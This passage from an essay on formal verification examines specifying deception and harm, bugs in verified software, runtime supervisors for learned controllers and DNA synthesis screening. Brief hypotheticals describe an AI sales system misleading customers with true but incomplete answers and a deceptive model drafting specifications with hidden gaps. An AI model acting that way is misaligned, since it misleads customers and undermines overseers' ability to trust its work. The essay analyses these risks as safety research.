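All these remedies depend on someone being able to recognise a wrong output. This is easy when the specification is for sorting, but much harder when it covers the rules people would most like a powerful AI system to follow.

Suppose a travel company's AI system sells a ticket that is refundable only for a £200 fee, and a customer asks whether it is refundable. If the specification requires only that the system never state anything false, the system could answer "Yes", which is true but misleading. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classes misleading true statements as a form of deception. The same specification would also forbid honest mistakes and any fiction the customer asked for. Requiring the system to state every relevant fact would leave "relevant" undefined, and requiring it to state every fact would let it put the fee on page 40, where the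 customer might not see it.

The specification could instead require that the system never cause the customer to believe something false. That would cover the fee. But *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that philosophers have criticised this traditional definition of deception as too broad, because it includes honest mistakes. A verifier would also need to know what the customer believes.

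*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) offers a formal definition that adds intention. A system deceives a person about a claim if:

- the system intentionally causes the person's decision;
- the person has a false belief about the claim;
- the system does not believe the claim.

This excludes honest mistakes, but it requires someone to establish what the system believes and intends, and the system's words aren't enough to show that. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a hypothetical program that flips one coin to decide whether to announce insider trading and another to decide whether to promise to admit it. A quarter of the time, it announces a crime and a cover-up, although it has no plans. The 2023 definition infers belief and intention from behaviour, including how the system would have acted in other circumstances, which a transcript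 doesn't show. The definition would also miss a system that training had led to believe whatever helped sales, since that system would believe its own false claims.

Auditors can judge whether a system was deceptive without establishing intent. *ASSERT* (2026) treats deception as a material misrepresentation in a conversation, judged against documents that the auditor supplies. This is practical for grading transcripts, but someone still has to decide what counts as "material", and that decision is not a mathematical specification.

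### "Causes no serious harm"

Under one natural definition, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) tests such definitions on a case in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels were about to kill everyone in the camp anyway, so the refugees would have been no better off without the bombing, and by this definition the drone did not harm them.

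The definition can also forbid too much. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) discusses a case in which Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been better off with them, but most people would say Alice failed to benefit him, not that she harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues propose that an action harms someone when it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being. The drone caused the refugees' deaths, so it harmed them if the default is that they live. But somebody has to choose the default. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need up to ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. Suppose Bob's well-being is 100 if unhurt, 60 after hitting the fence and 10 after the collision. He then ends up 40 below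 a default of 100 but 50 above a default of 10.

Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength because it makes clear what people disagree about. But a verifier can't resolve that disagreement, so people have to choose a number before they can prove anything.

The word "serious" is also hard to specify. If the rule is that nobody may lose more than £100, an agent could take £99 from each of a million people. If the rule instead limits the total loss to £1 million, the agent could still ruin several people.

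### Who writes the specification

Supporters of formal guarantees propose starting with narrow prohibitions, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's rule against access without valid credentials, rather than a complete definition of harm. AI systems would help draft the prohibitions, and people would make the final decision. The travel company could require every message about refunds to include a fixed sentence stating the fee in its records. Engineers could prove that the software enforces this rule, and the rule would have prevented the misleading "Yes". But the system could still add, falsely, that the airline usually waives the fee.

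Narrow prohibitions work best against accidents and known attacks. A capable system looking for a gap may find one, as Philipp's agent did after the ban on assumptions. Engineers can leave fewer gaps by listing what the system may do instead of what it may not do, but this makes the system less useful.

The main objection to having AI draft specifications is that people must trust the AI. Dai and colleagues say generating specifications automatically "only relocates the trust problem". A deceptive model could write a specification with a subtle gap and explain convincingly why it is complete. Dalal saw no sign of this. Claude took no shortcuts the team could find, and when a mistake in the definitions weakened a theorem, it would prove the stronger version the paper claimed. But its honest mistakes were already hard to spot, and a model trying to hide a mistake could probably make it even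 harder to find.

People depend less on a model's honesty when they use the model to find faults in specifications rather than to approve them. If a model reports that the sorting specification allows an empty list, anyone can confirm this in seconds, but the user has to take a report of no problems on trust. In the audit of the Annals statements, AI systems proposed corrections and mathematicians checked them. The same approach could work for the refund rule, with several competing models searching for messages that get round it. It would work less well for a general rule against harm, because people might disagree about whether a proposed counterexample was harmful.

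## Whether the assumptions about machines and the world hold

A system with a correct proof of the right specification can still fail in use, because a processor, a wet floor or a patient may not behave as assumed. Assumptions about the computer itself are the easiest to check, and engineers have used verified software long enough to see where it fails.

### How verified software has failed

In the years up to 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer, that compiler probably had a bug. They reported 325 bugs, 202 of them in the widely used compiler LLVM.

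CompCert, the verified compiler, did much better, but it was found to have six bugs that made it produce wrong code. One affected the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but CompCert's code evaluated it as false. All six bugs were in the unverified part of CompCert that first reads the C program. Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert could therefore put −44,432 in a field whose minimum is −32,768, though the next program in the chain caught the mistake.

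CompCert's developer then extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. Six processor-years of testing found no wrong code from the next version. Every other compiler tested had bugs in its optimising stages, which the proof covered in CompCert.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar pattern in the Lean version of zlib. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had Claude attack it. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the Lean code. One crash came from the code that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems proved about it. If a 156-byte file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program would run out of memory trying to make room for them.

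The overflow in Lean's runtime had a different cause. The runtime reserved n + 24 bytes to store n bytes, but a 64-bit sum goes back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records a fix that makes such requests fail safely.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. In more than eight months of searching, they found no bugs in the verified protocols, whereas mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

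Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the proof. One system, Verdi, relied on a single call to the operating system returning a client's whole request, but the call could return only part of it, which crashed the server. Another, Chapar, relied on the network never delivering a message twice, so a duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data. In the third, IronFleet, an operating-system signal at the wrong moment could make the verification tool accept an incorrect program.

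These were three research prototypes, so the exact counts may not carry over to other software. The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools were typically only a few hundred lines long, short enough to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only these parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Proofs that nobody checked

In 2026, a dispute broke out over libcrux, a cryptography library from Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a 32-bit counter could return to zero after about four billion messages, causing the library to reuse numbers that must never repeat.

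The other four were in specifications and proofs. One concerned a formula that expands a d-bit number x:

(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down

The specification had 1664 in place of 2ᵈ⁻¹, probably because its author copied the number from the formula above. With d = 1 and x = 0, the right answer is 0, but the specification gives 832. The running code used the right formula, so trying to prove that it matched the specification should have failed, but the project's settings made the checker accept that part without checking it.

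*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), by Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, gives another example, in code by Cryspen, which it calls "CE Labs." A lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit. Cryspen's status page listed the lemma's module as fully verified, but the default settings skipped the module's proofs, and no automated process ever turned on the full check.

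Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied on behalf of Cryspen that libcrux was a young library, that only some of its modules were verified, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published its examples in response to the last claim. Bhargavan also described the record of HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers found errors in the specifications twice in nine years. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany 135,000 lines of generated code.

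The two companies disagree about whether Cryspen described its guarantees honestly, but both found most of the bugs in unverified code. The checker had never run on the false lemma, which shows that buyers need evidence that someone ran the checker, on which modules and with which settings. The lemma therefore doesn't show that a checked proof can fail.

A checked theorem can also miss a bug if its assumptions exclude the cases where the bug occurs. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes such a bug in a virtual machine from Succinct that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and a partner had verified 62 of the machine's instructions against the official RISC-V description. One instruction adds two numbers to get the address of the next instruction. The standard requires the last bit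 of the sum to be set to zero, but Succinct's machine skipped that step. For a sum of 1,001, the machine should have jumped to 1,000, but it rejected the address.

The theorem about this instruction assumed that the sum was a multiple of four, in which case the last bit is already zero and the missing step makes no difference. A standard set of tests exposed the bug. Gunton expects little practical harm, because compilers almost never produce such addresses.

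Trying to prove code correct can also reveal bugs that tests miss. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports a bug in Rust code for the hash function SHA-3. The code worked when a program read all the output at once, but could put some bytes in the wrong place when the program read it in several steps. The AI agent couldn't complete the proof for that case, so it drafted a bug report and a one-line fix.

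Code covered by a checked proof has a good record so far, but the code and formal models around it have a much worse one. AI may widen this gap by making formal models quick to write. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which frontier AI systems wrote formal models of existing software. Almost all of these formal models were valid in form, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the real code. One, for example, kept old votes that the real program overwrites.

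### A small supervisor for a learned controller

A proof also depends on physical quantities that somebody has to measure. The usual way to keep their number small is the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes. A learned controller runs the system until a monitor detects that it is close to an unsafe state. The monitor then switches control to a simple, verified controller. A shield works similarly but overrides individual actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such a layer because realistic systems with learned parts cannot yet be completely verified.

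Suppose a neural network drives a forklift, and every T seconds a supervisor checks that the forklift can still stop before the nearest obstacle. The forklift's speed is v and the obstacle is d metres away. The motor can accelerate the forklift at a rate of at most a, and the brakes can slow it at a rate of at least b.

In the worst case, the network accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The forklift then covers vT + ½aT² and reaches a speed of v + aT. Stopping from that speed takes another (v + aT)²/(2b). The supervisor therefore leaves the network in control only if

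vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d

and otherwise brakes at once. If the condition holds, the forklift will still be able to stop at the next check, whatever the network does in between. This is the same invariant as for the car at the crossing, so a forklift that can stop at the start will never hit a stationary obstacle.

The proof depends on all five quantities. At a speed of 4 m/s, with a check every 0.1 seconds, acceleration of at most 2 m/s² and braking of at least 4 m/s², the left-hand side is 2.615 metres, so the supervisor lets the network continue if the obstacle is 2.62 metres away. The table shows what happens if one quantity is wrong and the network accelerates until the next check.

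| Quantity | Value the supervisor uses | True value | Speed at collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 3.0 m/s |
| Distance | 2.62 m | 2.32 m | 1.5 m/s |
| Speed | 4 m/s | 4.4 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
| Time between checks | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 3.2 m/s |

The theorem is true in every row, but its assumptions no longer match the forklift. Engineers can use more cautious values, but to allow for all four errors at once, the supervisor would have to require almost 8 metres of clear floor instead of 2.6. That may be fine in an open yard, but in a crowded warehouse the forklift would spend much of its time braking.

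### Recent results for learned controllers

Much current research tries to make supervisors less restrictive. A Simplex supervisor can leave the learned controller in charge only in states from which the verified controller is sure to recover, so it steps in too often if engineers can prove recovery for only a small set of states. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several verified controllers and calculate the safe set for current conditions while the robot moves. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and the supervisor also protected it from the mistakes of a controller trained by imitation.

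Some shields rely on a barrier function, a formula that gives every state a number and is meant to show that the system can't cross from safe states to unsafe ones. A neural network can learn this function. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that a shield carries no guarantee if nobody has verified its barrier function. The paper's method verifies the function while the system runs, for a short period ahead, instead of for every state in advance.

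The supervisor also has to know where things are. On many robots that information comes from a neural network that interprets camera images, so the guarantee again depends on a learned component. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) handles this by assuming the worst position error within a given set. For the forklift, that would mean subtracting the largest error in that set from the measured distance. This works only if the set includes every error that can occur. An allowance of 30 centimetres, for example, would not cover the case where the vision network misses a person completely.

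A second copy of the same vision network would probably miss a person the first copy missed. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors, which are less likely to share a fault.

Other researchers have a robot learn its own world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how each action will change those numbers. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that a safety controller built on such a model can behave unsafely when the numbers leave out the hazard. For example, an ordinary camera can't show whether a metal pan is hot, so a controller that relies only on its images may plan to touch a hot pan.

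*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses a method called conformal prediction to bound the probability that the model's error exceeds a limit. In the simplest version, engineers record the model's error on 99 trial runs and use the 95th smallest as the limit. If the next run comes from the same conditions as the trials, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it exceeds the limit at most 5% of the time. The planner then chooses actions that remain safe for any error up to the limit. Robots using this method were safer and better at reaching their goals than robots using earlier methods.

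The result assumes nothing about how the network works, but it does assume that conditions stay the same. Bad weather can break that assumption, and so can an opponent who chooses the conditions. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes a related point about cause and effect. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without being able to predict what a particular car will do when its own view gets worse, which is what a safety argument needs.

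### What a DNA synthesis machine could prove

A forklift's safety depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof of safety, which raises the question of how to prove safety when nobody knows which quantities affect it.

One meaning of "safe" is easy to specify. It adds a list to the signature check that Omohundro described, so that the machine makes a sequence only if it meets two conditions:

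- A biosafety board has signed exactly this sequence.
- No stretch of the sequence appears on a list of forbidden stretches.

Suppose the list contains only the six-letter run GATTAC. The program compares every six-letter run in the order with the list, and an order of n letters has n − 5 such runs. The proof uses the invariant that after i comparisons, none of the first i runs is on the list. When the program reaches the end, the invariant therefore shows that no run in the order is on the list. CCGATTACGG fails the check, and CCGATTTCGG passes.

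This proof also assumes that nobody can forge the board's signature or change the list, and that the chemical part of the machine produces the sequence in its memory. Engineers can test most of this, for example by reading back the DNA the machine has made. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easier goals, which is reasonable if "certain pathogens" means a fixed list.

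The proof doesn't establish that the product harms no one, because a sequence that differs from a listed one by a single letter may have the same effect in the body, and a new pathogen won't be on the list. In the more ambitious version that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". The system must reject sequences that people could use to make pathogens or toxins and accept those that could improve health.

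Nobody has a model of the human body complete enough to support a proof about everything a new molecule might do. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that about 40% of the RNA in the body is unknown, and that researchers recently found that some of it forms rectangles in the gut but have little idea what these do.

Even complete knowledge of the body wouldn't be enough to prove that an order will harm no one, because harm also depends on what people do with the product. The same toxin gene could help one laboratory develop an antidote and another develop a weapon. A verifier would also need to know who will have the material in five years and what they will want to do with it.

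Dalrymple and colleagues' other examples vary in the same way. In a data centre, the specification could require that customers' programs can't interfere with one another and that nobody exceeds a limit on computing power. Engineers can define and measure both. Another example is an AI system whose geoengineering plans verifiably stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Proving this would need a model of the climate, ecosystems and how governments respond.

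### Adding up the chances of failure

A simple inequality shows how much a proof contributes to safety in each of these cases. Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure to ε. If the model, the specification and the checker are all right, the true chance is at most ε. Otherwise, at least one of the three is wrong. Therefore

P(failure) ≤ ε + P(model wrong) + P(specification wrong) + P(checker wrong)

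The errors don't have to be independent. If two of them tend to occur together, the sum counts some cases twice and so overestimates the chance that at least one error occurs.

The figures in the table are invented, but they show what matters.

| | Proved bound | Model wrong | Specification wrong | Checker wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1.1011% |
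| Proved bound 1,000 times smaller | 0.0000001% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1.1010% |
| Model errors halved | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.6011% |

Almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Halving that chance would nearly halve the total risk, while making the proved bound a thousand times smaller would hardly change it. A perfect checker would also make almost no difference here, though it would matter a great deal if a powerful prover were attacking the checker.

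A tight proof matters more when a system acts many times, because the bounds on its chance of failure add up, as they did for the fleet of cars. Over a million actions, the starting bound of one in a million per action adds up to 100%, while the smaller bound of one in a billion adds up to only 0.1%. An error in the specification is there from the first action, so its chance counts only once. Errors in the model of the world may be of either kind. A wrong formula is also there from the start, but a floor can become wet on any day, so that chance adds up over time.

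The sum is an upper limit, and the real risk may be far lower because a wrong assumption often does no harm, as with the skipped step in Succinct's machine. But an attacker can look for the errors that do. If one state in a billion breaks the model, ordinary use may never reach it, while an attacker who finds it can reach it every time.

Engineers can estimate all four terms from tests and past failures for a claim such as "this sequence is not on the list". When the claim is "this sequence harms no one", however, nobody can give a defensible figure for the chance that the model is wrong. The inequality still holds, but if that term could be as high as 100%, the total could be too.

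### Cautious models and monitoring

Dalrymple and colleagues address the risk of a wrong model mainly through conservative models and monitoring. They also argue that if no model is accurate enough to guarantee a specification, probably nothing else can guarantee it. This is a fair reply to anyone proposing another route to the same guarantee, but it does not help a developer decide whether to release a system without a guarantee.

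Engineers can build a conservative model of the forklift by measuring its braking on the wettest floor they expect. A model that included every response the human body might have to a new virus would include death, so the verifier would reject every order, except perhaps those for sequences already known to be harmless. A list of approved sequences would do the same without a model of the body.

Monitoring can reduce the second term in the sum. If a monitor catches nine out of ten model errors in time for a backup system to prevent harm, that term falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the total in the table falls to about 0.2%. But the backup must not depend on the assumption that has failed.

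The forklift doesn't meet either condition by default. It may not detect that the floor is slippery until it brakes, and its backup system is the brakes, which depend on the same grip. Engineers could have it brake briefly every few metres to measure the grip, or slow down whenever a sensor detects water. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions. Such a backup might be guaranteed only to stop the car safely at the roadside, and need only a rough map and working brakes.

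A DNA synthesis company can monitor its machines for tampering and its customers for suspicious orders, but it can't observe whether a new sequence causes disease until somebody has been exposed to the product. If the product is a contagious virus, the first sign would be people getting sick, and switching off the machine then would not stop the spread.
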